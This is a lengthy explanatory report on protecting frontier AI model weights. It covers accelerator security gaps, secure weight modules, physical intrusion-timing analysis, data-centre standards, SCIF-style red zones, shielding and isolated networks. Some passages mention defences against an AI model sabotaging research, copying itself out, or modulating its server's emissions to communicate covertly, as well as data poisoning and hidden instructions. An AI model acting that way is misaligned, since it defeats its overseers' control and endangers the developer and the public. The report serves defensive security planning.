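RAND's SL5 describes a level of protection but does not specify in engineering detail the chips that would achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to supply that detail. It is a preliminary, non-binding draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation that works with AI developers, data-centre companies and government specialists. It deals with accelerators inside a "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network where machines may handle the weights directly. Shielded racks and rooms come under separate requirements.

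The table compares the main demands with what NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators offer. It takes the gaps from the draft and the features from the two accounts of NVIDIA's system described above.

| The draft's requirement | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|
| An identity fixed in hardware, with attestation that doesn't rely on the host server | Has its own root of trust and signs its own attestation report |
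| The accelerator itself controls access to its memory, and the host can't override it | Isolation depends on the CPU's protected area |
| The accelerator runs only signed code, including the small programs that do the arithmetic | Checks its own firmware, but wider code verification depends on the CPU |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Encrypts these links in confidential mode |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory | Physical attacks lie outside commercial threat models |
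| A safeguard against combining permitted operations to leak data | No mechanism |

Reliance on the CPU is the most serious of these gaps because TEE.fail broke the CPU's security. If the accelerator controlled its own memory and checked its own code, a compromised CPU would be a smaller problem. The draft requires the accelerator to block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and to finish encrypting its results before restoring that access.

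Even if an accelerator accepts only approved operations, an attacker who controls the host may be able to run them in an unintended order, so that individually harmless steps together copy out part of the weights (see the last row). Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is firmware that checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also doesn't require trusting the CPU. The other is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. A developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it may complicate the developer's engineering.

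The draft calls for detection of tampering and a response that may include erasing sensitive data, but lets each organisation choose the mechanisms based on its own risk assessment. It also calls on chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because a back door built into the chip would bypass all the other protections.

The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Hardware features take years to develop, so it urges developers to talk to chip makers while designs can still change. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a whole rack at close to normal speed. That would remove one reason for leaving protection switched off, but neither speed nor scale shows that a rack can withstand someone who opens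 it.

### Devices that never release the weights

A more radical option is to build a device that can use the weights but has no command for exporting them. RAND proposed in 2024 that developers work towards such hardware, modelled on the hardware security module, which lets its owner sign or decrypt with a key that never leaves the device. *AI Security Priorities* develops the idea into a "secure weight module" (SWM) and ranks it eighth in importance. Neither the SWM nor confidential computing is among the agenda's ten most cost-effective projects.

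An SWM would store the weights and do all the calculation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. The weights would go into a write-once store, separate from the memory for prompts and answers, and fixed pathways between the two would stop the weights from entering that memory. A user could do little except send prompts and receive answers. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything outside its permitted operations. The design would have so few parts that engineers might prove mathematically that it has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for a general-purpose processor with billions of transistors. The module's memory would also sit inside the enclosure, so an attacker would have to get through the case before attaching a device such as an interposer.

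Building an SWM is much harder than building an existing security module, which contains fairly simple circuits, because the enclosure would need to hold something close to a complete GPU. The agenda's target is for an SWM to run large models with a performance loss of, for example, less than 10 per cent. Since a large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, either the enclosure would have to hold several or the modules would need protected links between them, and each link is another point an attacker could target.

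There is also no adequate standard to build to. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is a starting point, but it was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. The agenda reports that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against such attackers, and says the full module is probably several years from production. Nobody has yet built this hardware, so it may be safer to plan around the upper end of these forecasts.

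The design also suits only some stages of a model's development and use. Training constantly changes the weights, which a write-once store can't allow, and many researchers need to look inside the model. A developer that put every customer-facing copy in an SWM would still have usable weights on its training cluster.

An attacker with ordinary access can also collect a model's outputs and train another model to imitate it, without touching the enclosure. This technique is called distillation. The agenda suggests returning less detailed outputs, adding carefully measured noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a security module can offer without revealing its key. Nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models, whose outputs must be informative for customers to pay for them.

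## Layers of protection at a site and the standards that describe them

Servers that support confidential computing can't withstand someone who opens the case, so a site has to keep intruders away or at least delay them until guards arrive. The main method of measuring how well a site does this comes from the protection of nuclear plants and materials, and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, published much of the work on it. Commercial data centres use many of the same fences, locks and cameras, but the general security standards most owners follow don't require anyone to calculate whether the guards would arrive in time.

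### Deterrence, detection, delay and response

The *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) explains that a protection system can deter an attacker or, if that fails, defeat the attacker by combining detection, delay and response.

Deterrence works when a site looks too difficult to attack. Whitehead and colleagues leave it out of their calculations because it is nearly impossible to measure, and they warn against treating an absence of attacks as proof that it worked. A data centre may have gone unattacked because nobody was interested in attacking it.

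Detection begins when a sensor is triggered or a person notices something. The alarm must then reach an operator, who judges whether it is real, usually from a camera picture. An alarm that nobody has assessed doesn't count as a detection, and a presentation by Sandia National Laboratories (2024) lists assessment separately from detection and delay. The chance of detection is therefore the chance of sensing the intruder, multiplied by the chances of transmitting the alarm and assessing it correctly. If a fence sensor picks up 95 per cent of climbers, the signal gets through 99 per cent of the time and the operator judges it correctly 96 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.90.

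Animals, wind and rain also set off sensors, and an operator who sees these nuisance alarms all night may stop taking alarms seriously. Designers can reduce the problem by sounding the alarm only when two different kinds of sensor trigger within a short time of each other. By Whitehead and colleagues' formula, two sensors that each produce one nuisance alarm an hour would together produce only one every 60 hours if both had to trigger within the same minute. But a real intruder must then trigger both sensors too. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of intruders, independently of the other, the pair detects only 81 per cent.

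Delay is the time an intruder needs to get through barriers and cross the ground between them. Response has two parts, interruption and neutralisation. Interruption means enough guards reach the right place to make the intruder stop and deal with them. Neutralisation means the guards then capture the intruder, drive the intruder off or otherwise end the attack.

### The rule of timely detection

Guards can stop an intruder only if the barriers left after the alarm delay the intruder for longer than the guards take to respond. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) illustrates three ways this can fail: the alarm comes too late, the barriers after it are too weak, or the guards are too slow. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route where detection still leaves the guards enough time. An alarm from a sensor beyond that point comes too late for the guards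 to stop the attack, though it may help the police afterwards.

The formula for the chance of a timely alarm, which engineers call the probability of interruption, appears in Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course. If the sensors up to the critical detection point detect an intruder with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, then:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

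Each bracket is the chance that one sensor misses the intruder, so their product is the chance that all of them do.

Suppose an intruder has to get through four layers to reach a server, and each layer has a sensor that triggers when the attack on that layer begins.

| Layer | Delay | Chance of detection | Delay still ahead when the sensor triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 minute | 0.8 | 7 minutes |
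| Building door | 2 minutes | 0.9 | 6 minutes |
| Hall door | 2 minutes | makes no difference here | 4 minutes |
| Rack | 2 minutes | makes no difference here | 2 minutes |

If the guards need five minutes to arrive, an alarm from either the fence or the building door comes in time. The chance that at least one of the two sensors works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. If the guards need six and a half minutes, the building door's alarm comes half a minute too late. Only the fence sensor can then give a timely alarm, and the chance that it does is 0.8.

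The example also shows where spending would help. A perfect sensor on the hall door would add nothing, because it would leave the guards only four minutes to respond. With the slower guards, a rack that takes three minutes to open instead of two would bring the figure back to 0.98, because the intruder would still be seven minutes from finishing when the building door's sensor triggered. An extra minute at the fence would leave the figure at 0.8, because the intruder would spend that minute before reaching the building door.

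The position of the sensor also matters. Analysts using Sandia's software must specify whether detection comes at the beginning, middle or end of each delay. If the sensors in the example triggered only after the intruder broke through each layer, the fence alarm would leave six minutes and the building door alarm would leave four. The chance of a timely alarm would then be 0.8 with the faster guards and zero with the slower ones.

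In Sandia's example, a saboteur tries to destroy a pump at a nuclear plant. The fence, outer door, wall, inner door and pump take 6, 84, 120, 84 and 20 seconds to defeat. Detection comes at the end of each delay, with probabilities of 0.1 at the fence and 0.6 at the outer door. The guards need two minutes to respond, so only detection at those two points gives them enough time, and the chance of interruption is 0.64. It rises to 0.9973 if the guards respond in 40 seconds, the pump takes 50 seconds to destroy and the probability of detection at the outer door is 0.9. According to the course, the site probably doesn't need all three improvements. By the same formula, either faster guards or a tougher pump alone would give 0.89, and better detection at the outer door alone would give 0.91.

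A thief usually has to get out again after reaching the target, which gives guards more time to respond than they would have against a saboteur. The 33 minutes needed to copy the two-terabyte model to a portable drive also count as delay, so the guards in the example would have plenty of time even if the alarm was only raised at the rack. But a thief who pulls out a drive that already holds the weights avoids that wait, and someone who only wants to smash the server needs just the time it takes to smash it.

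### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the sensors' chances of failure is valid only if the sensors fail independently. A power cut, a sleepy operator or a hacker in the alarm system could defeat both at once. If there is one chance in ten of such a shared failure, the 0.98 chance of detection in the example falls to 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Adding more sensors to the same alarm system would hardly raise that figure.

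The example also treats times as fixed. A response time includes reporting and assessing the alarm, contacting the guards, and the guards' preparation and travel, any of which can vary. Suppose the guards take five minutes on half of all nights and six and a half on the other half. Their average of 5.75 minutes is just fast enough for both sensors to count, so a calculation based on the average gives 0.98. The true figure is 0.89, halfway between 0.98 for the faster nights and 0.8 for the slower ones. Sandia therefore tells analysts to enter a response time that the guards can reliably meet, which is normally longer than their average. *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) accounts for the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values, for several routes into a nuclear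 facility.

Sandia scores a site by its weakest route, because an intruder can choose which route to take. Analysts draw the site as a series of areas around the target and list every way through each boundary, including ducts, roofs and loading doors. A theft analysis may combine each way in with each way out, so 20 ways in and 20 ways out make 400 complete routes. If an unalarmed roof hatch in the example let an intruder go straight to the hall door, the chance of a timely alarm on that route would be zero, however good the fence. Whitehead and colleagues likewise warn against putting an expensive vault door in a wall that someone could break through with hand tools in a few seconds.

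Guards who arrive in time may still lose, so a simple measure of a system's effectiveness multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance of neutralisation. Guards who arrive in time 98 per cent of the time and then win half of their encounters would stop 49 per cent of attacks. Sandia's course text defines effectiveness this way, although the accompanying slides call the method "now-discredited". They keep it only because it would be impractical in a course to write a detailed scenario of the attack and test it with simulations and mock battles.

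The calculation works least well for insiders. An insider may start at any point along the route, and a technician whose badge opens the hall door doesn't set off an alarm there. Sandia analyses insiders separately, using worksheets on what each kind of employee knows, can reach and can authorise.

### From the gate to the rack

A typical visit to a large commercial data centre starts with someone inside registering the visitor in advance, though practice varies. At the fence, a guard checks the visitor's name against a list and opens a vehicle barrier. In reception, staff check a passport or driving licence and issue a temporary badge. The visitor then goes through a mantrap, a small chamber whose inner door stays locked until the outer door has closed, which makes it hard to slip in behind someone else. An escort takes the visitor to the data hall, where regular staff typically need a fingerprint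 or other second proof as well as a badge. In a colocation centre, the last barrier is the tenant's locked cage or rack. Cameras cover most of the route, and operators in a control room watch the alarms.

Whitehead and colleagues judge entrance controls by how many authorised people they let through in a given time, how often they admit an impostor and how often they turn away an authorised person. These goals conflict. If 500 people a day use a fingerprint reader that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, guards must deal with five wrongly rejected people a day, and an impostor may find it easier to pose as one of them than to fool the reader.

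Many of these steps establish who someone is but do little to slow down a person with tools. A glass mantrap may stop an impostor but delay someone with a sledgehammer for only a few seconds. The response may also be weak, because guards at commercial sites are often told to observe and call the police. The response time then depends on how quickly the police arrive.

Police response time matters more for AI data centres because of where new ones are being built. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about half of US data centres in April 2024 were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, but that companies are building new AI sites, especially for training, in more remote areas such as parts of Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming to be near power plants. If the nearest police station is half an hour away, doors and locks that delay an intruder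 for seven minutes are not enough, and the owner has to pay for guards who can respond themselves or for much stronger barriers.

### RAND's physical measures at each level

RAND's security levels include physical measures for the places that hold weights. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Main physical measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Keep weights mainly in a standard cloud provider's data centres, which have guards |
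| SL2 | Guard the data centre and admit only authorised people; restrict and log visits; put cameras, alarms and guards in offices |
| SL3 | Place at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; search for intruders about hourly and for unauthorised devices about monthly; hire testers to try to get in |
| SL4 | Add more guards and electronic surveillance; log all access meticulously; ban devices near the machines that store weights; protect against eavesdropping and the simplest spying on electromagnetic signals |
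| SL5 | Increase guarding significantly again; supervise everyone who enters; inspect devices rigorously and routinely; disable most communication in hardware |

A developer that rents from a standard cloud provider automatically meets the physical requirements for its data centres up to SL2. SL3 is the first level at which it may have to request special arrangements. The developer must then provide the security itself or hire a high-end professional service, rather than leave it to the building's owner.

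RAND's physical measures for SL1 to SL3 don't specify how long a door must hold or how quickly guards must arrive, so two flimsy locked doors would satisfy the rule about entrances. Owners can still apply Sandia's method to these measures, such as the hourly search. If a thief arrives at a random moment and needs 33 minutes to copy the full two-terabyte file, there is about a 56 per cent chance that a search takes place during the copying. For the compressed file, which takes about eight minutes, the chance is 14 per cent. These figures assume that every search finds the thief and that the thief doesn't know the schedule. Hourly searches are therefore useful against someone who hides in the building overnight, but they don't replace an alarm on the door.

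A monthly search for hidden devices has a similar limit, since a device planted the day after a search may stay there for almost a month. Regular searches still shorten the time a device can collect passwords or send out data.

### The general standards

Customers can't usually inspect a data centre themselves, so they rely on certificates and audit reports. According to Aragon's slides, the design of any protection system begins with three questions: what to protect, what to protect it against, and how much protection is adequate. For a US nuclear plant, the regulator answers much of the second question by defining a "design basis threat", the attacker the plant must be able to defeat. The standards in the table mostly let the owner decide what to protect against.

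| Standard | What it requires physically | Who checks | Which attacker it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls | Lists of authorised people, entrance controls, monitoring, visitor records, control of deliveries, emergency power and fire protection | The agency using the system; for cloud services sold to agencies, usually an independent assessor under the FedRAMP programme | No fixed attacker. The catalogue covers foreign intelligence services, but agencies choose a set of controls by the harm a failure would do |
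| ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security | A process for assessing risks; the 2022 edition lists 14 physical controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out | An accredited certification body, with regular follow-up audits | Whichever attackers the organisation's own risk assessment includes |
| SOC 2, an American form of audit report | Controls that the company designs to meet general criteria, including limiting physical access to authorised people | An independent accountant, who examines the design on one date (Type 1) or how the controls worked over a period (Type 2) | No fixed attacker |
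| TIA-942, a US telecommunications industry standard for data centres | Features of the building, power, cooling, cabling and physical security, graded in four levels | An independent certifier, if the owner wants a certificate | No fixed attacker; the levels mainly reflect resilience |
| EN 50600, a European series for data centres | Protection of each area according to one of four classes | An independent certifier, if the owner wants a certificate | Whichever threats the owner's risk analysis includes |

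These audits are better evidence that a site follows its routine procedures than that it could resist an attack. A SOC 2 auditor who samples six months of visitor records can establish that reception checked identities and that former employees' badges no longer worked. Many real intrusions depend on failures of this kind, so the check is useful. But a site could pass it and still have guards who arrive half a minute too late, because the auditor tests whether the company's controls work as described, not how well they would withstand a particular attacker.

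The highest tier of TIA-942 can mislead for a different reason. Lee explains that the four tiers reflect a site's resilience, and that physical security is one part of the design alongside power, cooling and cabling. A top-tier site should keep running when a generator fails, but its rating does not measure how well it would resist a spy.

RAND sees the flexibility of some general frameworks as a strength for companies that mainly bear their own losses. It is a weakness when a theft could harm everyone else, because two companies can follow the same framework and disagree widely about how much security is enough. RAND's attacker classes are meant to prevent this, as the design basis threat is for nuclear plants. RAND also includes existing standards in its security levels. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which protects sensitive government information held by contractors. SL4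 includes compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standard, but it has many other requirements, so a cloud provider can't claim SL4 just because it meets FedRAMP High. At SL5, RAND expects protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, which is kept in facilities built to the rules in ICD 705.

### Where the standards fall short for AI

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compares widely used standards with the needs of an AI training site. The standards it covers include SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO 27001, SOC 2, two broader NIST frameworks and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. To keep the comparison manageable, FAI considered a data centre with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models, and looked for places where the standards' assumptions about the equipment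 no longer hold.

FAI concludes that the standards work for the environments they were written for, but that they weren't written with AI training in mind. One gap is that an ordinary backup policy may not protect checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, as full copies of the model. Another is the management network, which staff use to restart or reconfigure servers remotely through small controllers on each one. An intruder who reaches that network can potentially compromise the whole cluster. Monitoring is also harder, because accelerators exchange so much data with one another that the usual inspection tools may not keep up.

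FAI finds that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against spying on the signals equipment gives off, except at classified sites. SP 800-53, for example, contains a control for this kind of leakage, but none of its standard baselines includes it, not even the one for high-impact systems. An agency or company has to decide to add it.

FAI recommends starting from that high-impact baseline and writing an "overlay", a document that adds, removes or adapts controls for a particular setting. An overlay for AI training could list checkpoints among the most sensitive assets and restore the control for leaking signals. This is probably the quickest route, since auditors and operators already know the baseline. However, FAI compared documents, so its work can show that a standard omits something but not whether careful operators have already filled the gap themselves.

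*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It states that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres and that the sites now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. IAPS calls for a new standard, introduced in phases, that starts with current best practice and later adds protection against sophisticated states. Governments could then make the standard a condition of contracts or chip exports, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. IAPS wants this soon because designing security into a building is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards, and some features are impractical to add later.

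The two proposals differ less than they seem to, because the first phase of IAPS's standard could well be an overlay of the kind FAI wants. The later phases are harder, because a standard can't usefully require equipment that nobody makes, and IAPS says the defences against advanced states still need government-funded research. It lists attacks through leaking signals, tampering with hardware before installation, and theft of weights over management networks among the neglected threats.

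IAPS said there was no specific standard, and FAI apparently still agreed in February 2026, since it offered its recommendations as a stopgap until someone develops one. NIST has been working on overlays for securing AI systems, and the Cloud Security Alliance has a matrix of AI controls, but FAI thinks both need to be extended to cover AI infrastructure. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard covers rooms and racks as well as chips, but it is meant for sites that expect attacks from the most capable states.

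## Facilities designed to withstand intelligence services

In one operation, an intelligence service might recruit a technician, tamper with a part before delivery and record the radio signals that leak from a server. Most data-centre owners never plan for these methods. Two designs from 2026 aim to withstand such an attacker. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard covers a developer's whole isolated research operation, while RAND's secure inference data centre only runs finished models. RAND's statements on whether this level is achievable seem to conflict, since it called SL5 impossible in 2024 but said in 2026 that proven technology was enough to build such a site.

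### What changes when the attacker is a leading state

Owners can trust their software less when the attacker is a state, because a state may know of flaws that the software's maker doesn't. Security engineers call them zero-days because the maker has had no days to fix them. RAND cites its own earlier study, in which the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the maker.

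RAND argues that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different kind of threat from an attacker with two. A series of defences can survive two failures, but 50 zero-days may be enough to defeat every defence, including the monitoring software that should raise the alarm. RAND therefore expects four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer, four layers let through about 6 per cent of attempts and eight let through 0.4 per cent. As with Sandia's sensors, this works only if the layers are independent, because products that share one supplier's code may fail together.

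A state can also do more with the same budget, because reusing a tool it already has for breaking into a particular router costs little. An owner who judges the danger by what the attack would cost a newcomer will therefore underestimate it.

The threat of arrest probably deters foreign spies less than it does local criminals. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage as the most important project, ahead of every technical measure. A company can't threaten a foreign government, so it has to rely mostly on making its buildings and machines harder to attack.

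### The draft SL5 standard

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, lists all six of the draft's authors as members of its SL5 team in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They drew on a technical group of about 100 people. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's CISO, Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Contributors don't necessarily endorse the contents, so the acknowledgements don't show which companies will adopt the standard.

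The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer probably can't rebuild its data centre in that time, though it can change its network rules.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for the attacker RAND calls OC5, which has 1,000 people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their scope is wider than that of RAND's 2024 study. They aim to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft, and to protect research methods, training data and model outputs as well as weights. They also treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as an insider threat, although version 0.1 has no measures specific to it.

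Their main example is a developer close to fully automating AI research. They expect it to get more value from its model's research than from selling access to the model. That makes isolation more affordable, because the developer loses less by keeping its best model off the internet.

### Red zones and the SCIF rules

US intelligence agencies already have rules for protecting sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms and buildings used for classified intelligence, from foreign spies. These rules are set out in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which took effect in 2010, and its technical standards. The draft adopts a subset of them with three changes. The rules protect covered models (those the developer decides need SL5) and other secrets instead of classified information, the company does its own vetting instead of relying on government clearances,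 and the company's CSO or site security manager approves the finished building.

The rules that apply depend on what the developer wants to protect. Some training techniques can leak in a brief conversation, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so soundproofing matters a great deal to a developer protecting them. It matters much less to one protecting only its weights, which are too large to convey in speech.

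The draft divides sites into red and black zones. Machines may process or store protected information only in red zones. Black zones may be in the same building but have no network path to that information. Everything that connects to the isolated network must be in a red zone, so a researcher who wants to use it from an office in San Francisco needs a room there built to the same rules.

A red zone has these main features:

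- The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, soundproofed barrier. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and then they must be shielded and impossible to open.
- Every entrance and exit has a mantrap that asks for at least two proofs of identity and has sensors to catch a second person slipping through.
- Sensors cover every way in, and motion detectors cover the space inside.
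- All equipment uses cables, with no wireless devices and no conferencing cameras or microphones.

Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in government-approved containers. Servers cannot run inside a safe, so a working data hall would presumably need the five-minute response, while 15 minutes might be enough for a store of backup drives. A site that needs a five-minute response cannot rely on a distant police station, and by Sandia's method, its barriers beyond the first reliable sensor must hold for longer than five minutes.

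### Shielding a hall full of accelerators

TEMPEST protection reduces the radio and electrical signals through which computers can leak secrets such as encryption keys. The draft requires radio shielding around each red zone and power equipment that stops anyone from learning about the machines through the electricity supply. It also requires a second shield around every rack that processes a covered model. Thiergart and colleagues give a further, more speculative reason for the second shield, which is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its server's emissions to communicate with the outside.

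The racks must meet an NSA specification of 100 decibels for frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A decibel figure expresses a ratio of power on a logarithmic scale:

attenuation in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

Every 10 decibels of shielding reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 decibels reduces it by a factor of ten billion. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the shield has the same effect as moving the listener 100,000 times further away. A listener one metre from the shielded rack would receive about as much power as a listener 100 kilometres from an unshielded rack. This comparison is rough because signals behave differently very close to their source.

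Any gap can ruin the shield. If a badly fitted door lets through one millionth of the signal power, the whole rack provides only 60 decibels of protection, however thick its walls are.

An AI data hall is much harder to shield than an office because it uses far more power. A person at a desk may use a few hundred watts of electricity, whereas one rack of recent accelerators can use more than 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The shield should have no gaps, but it has to let power in and heat out. Power cables can also carry unwanted signals through the shield, so each line needs a filter that passes mains current at 50 or 60 hertz and blocks everything from 1 kilohertz upwards. Filters that can handle the current for a whole hall are large.

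Cooling air can pass through a honeycomb of metal tubes that are too narrow for radio waves to travel along. At 10 gigahertz a wave is three centimetres long. A round tube much narrower than that weakens the signal by about 32 decibels for every tube-width of length, so tubes five millimetres wide must be a little over 16 millimetres long to reach 100 decibels. The fans must work harder to push air through them. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, but every pipe must still pass through the shield. Technicians also have to open the racks to replace failed parts, and an open rack gives little protection.

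Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that serve several red zones, and whether a group of machines holding weights needs its own rack, room or building. Architects can't settle a floor plan without some of these answers, which is a problem for a standard meant to help developers start building early. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that AI data centres may need an updated ICD 705.

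### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, but it can link several of the developer's buildings through encrypted lines. Traffic on each line must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data. The draft also requires traffic from a weight enclave to run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves a red zone, even if it is encrypted. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. An owner could install such conduit much more easily between neighbouring buildings on its own land than between cities.

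Each weight enclave, where machines may handle the weights directly, must be at a single site. Training, inference and research on a model's inner workings take place there. The enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, so researchers can't improvise experiments there. They have more freedom in the rest of the isolated network, where AI-generated experiments can run in confined environments without access to the weights.

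Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and the limit holds even if nobody notices a theft attempt. As IAPS points out, nobody can memorise or recite terabytes of weights, so a thief has to move the file. The draft doesn't set a figure for the limit. If a developer wanted the theft of a compressed 500-gigabyte copy to take ten years, the limit would be roughly 12,700 bits a second (four trillion bits over about 316 million seconds), or about 250 words of plain English a second.

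That is plenty for one reader but very little for a company with thousands of AI agents doing research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, sending out only combined results, and deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They warn that the limit works only while models are much larger than the outputs people need from them.

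Incoming data is a harder problem. It stays in a physically separate staging area while software checks it for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, and people review doubtful cases. But according to the draft, the best available checks are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An intelligence service might therefore influence a model through its training data without entering the building or connecting to the network.

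### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's design for a secure inference data centre, published in August 2026, narrows the security problem by excluding training. It divides the system into separate parts, controls how they exchange data, and includes only the features needed for inference.

The design's one-way links are called data diodes. In a common type, one end has a light source and the other only a light sensor, so no command can reverse the flow. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) contrasts this with a firewall, whose rules an attacker could change through a software flaw. It also describes two older security models that explain why one-way links are useful. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, secrets stay safe even in a compromised system if no information can leave it. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems can't corrupt a trusted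 one if it receives nothing from them.

A site that answers questions can't fully meet either condition, because prompts must enter and answers must leave. A diode controls which way data flows, not what it contains, so a compromised machine could still hide pieces of the weights in its answers. Splitting the system reduces this risk if the part that sends answers has no access to the stored weights and can accept only certain kinds of message.

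RAND wants formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for the protocols between these parts and for the components that need the most assurance. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible message, and a design with fewer features leaves less to prove. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, so a proof about messages doesn't rule out leaked radio signals or secret changes to the chip at the factory.

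*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes very similar choices. Comer and Young used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an engineering method that starts from the losses an owner wants to avoid rather than from a list of possible attacks. They then removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. Their design is for a custom-built data centre that runs fixed software without networking, restricts what anyone can bring in, and keeps very few people on site. Users must accept delays and interruptions. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

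The slides don't name RAND's project, but they probably describe it or a closely related one. Comer gives a RAND email address, the slides date from about four months before RAND's report, and both designs have fixed software and restricted access. But Comer and Young rule out networking, while RAND allows limited connectivity. RAND also recommends its design for emergency response, which seems a poor use for a service that is available only intermittently. The designers may have changed their minds between March and August, or they may have meant emergency planning rather than urgent questions during a disaster.

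| | Draft SL5 standard | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work it supports | Training, research and internal use of models | Running finished models |
| Connections | Isolated network across several sites, with weight enclaves confined to one site each | Limited connectivity, with one-way links |
| Software | Signed code in enclaves; more freedom elsewhere on the network | Fixed |
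| Readiness | Aims for 2028 or 2029; suitable accelerators may not exist in time | RAND says proven technologies are enough |

### Whether SL5 is feasible

RAND's two statements are compatible because they concern different systems. In 2024 RAND assumed that a developer would want its model constantly available to customers online. It said that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark already called for completely isolated storage of weights not in use. The main difficulty was protecting weights while they were being used to serve customers, which RAND thought needed more research and development. The 2026 design avoids much of that difficulty by using a purpose-built site and giving up the constant connection.

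In exchange, the owner loses many of the uses that make AI models profitable. A site with fixed software and little connectivity is poorly suited to a public chatbot, which needs to answer within seconds at any hour. It is also poorly suited to a coding assistant, which may need to search the web and run programs on other computers, and which its developer may want to update every few weeks. The site would suit an intelligence agency that sends in a batch of documents and can wait for the analysis, which fits RAND's recommendation to use the design for national security and pilot projects.

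RAND's claim that an owner could build such a site today also needs some caution. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the complete site is unproven even if the separate technologies are proven. Custom equipment also takes time to make. *AI Security Priorities*, published a month earlier with several RAND authors, still lists tamper-resistant hardware for weights as something to design and build. RAND's claim can still be right if the site relies instead on excellent walls and guards to keep attackers away from the chips.

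Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the level that he and his co-authors defined in 2024. That seems reasonable, since the goal looks achievable but nobody has demonstrated it. Even a finished site would be hard to test, because no company can hire an OC5 attacker to try to break in. This may be why RAND defined SL5 as a level that an owner could "plausibly" claim to have reached.

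### Training across several sites

A developer may want to divide one training run among several sites because no single location has enough electricity. In a common method, each site trains on different data, and the sites combine their updates to the model after every step. If two sites trained the two-terabyte model from earlier this way, and each sent two terabytes of updates every 30 seconds, each would send about 533 billion bits a second.

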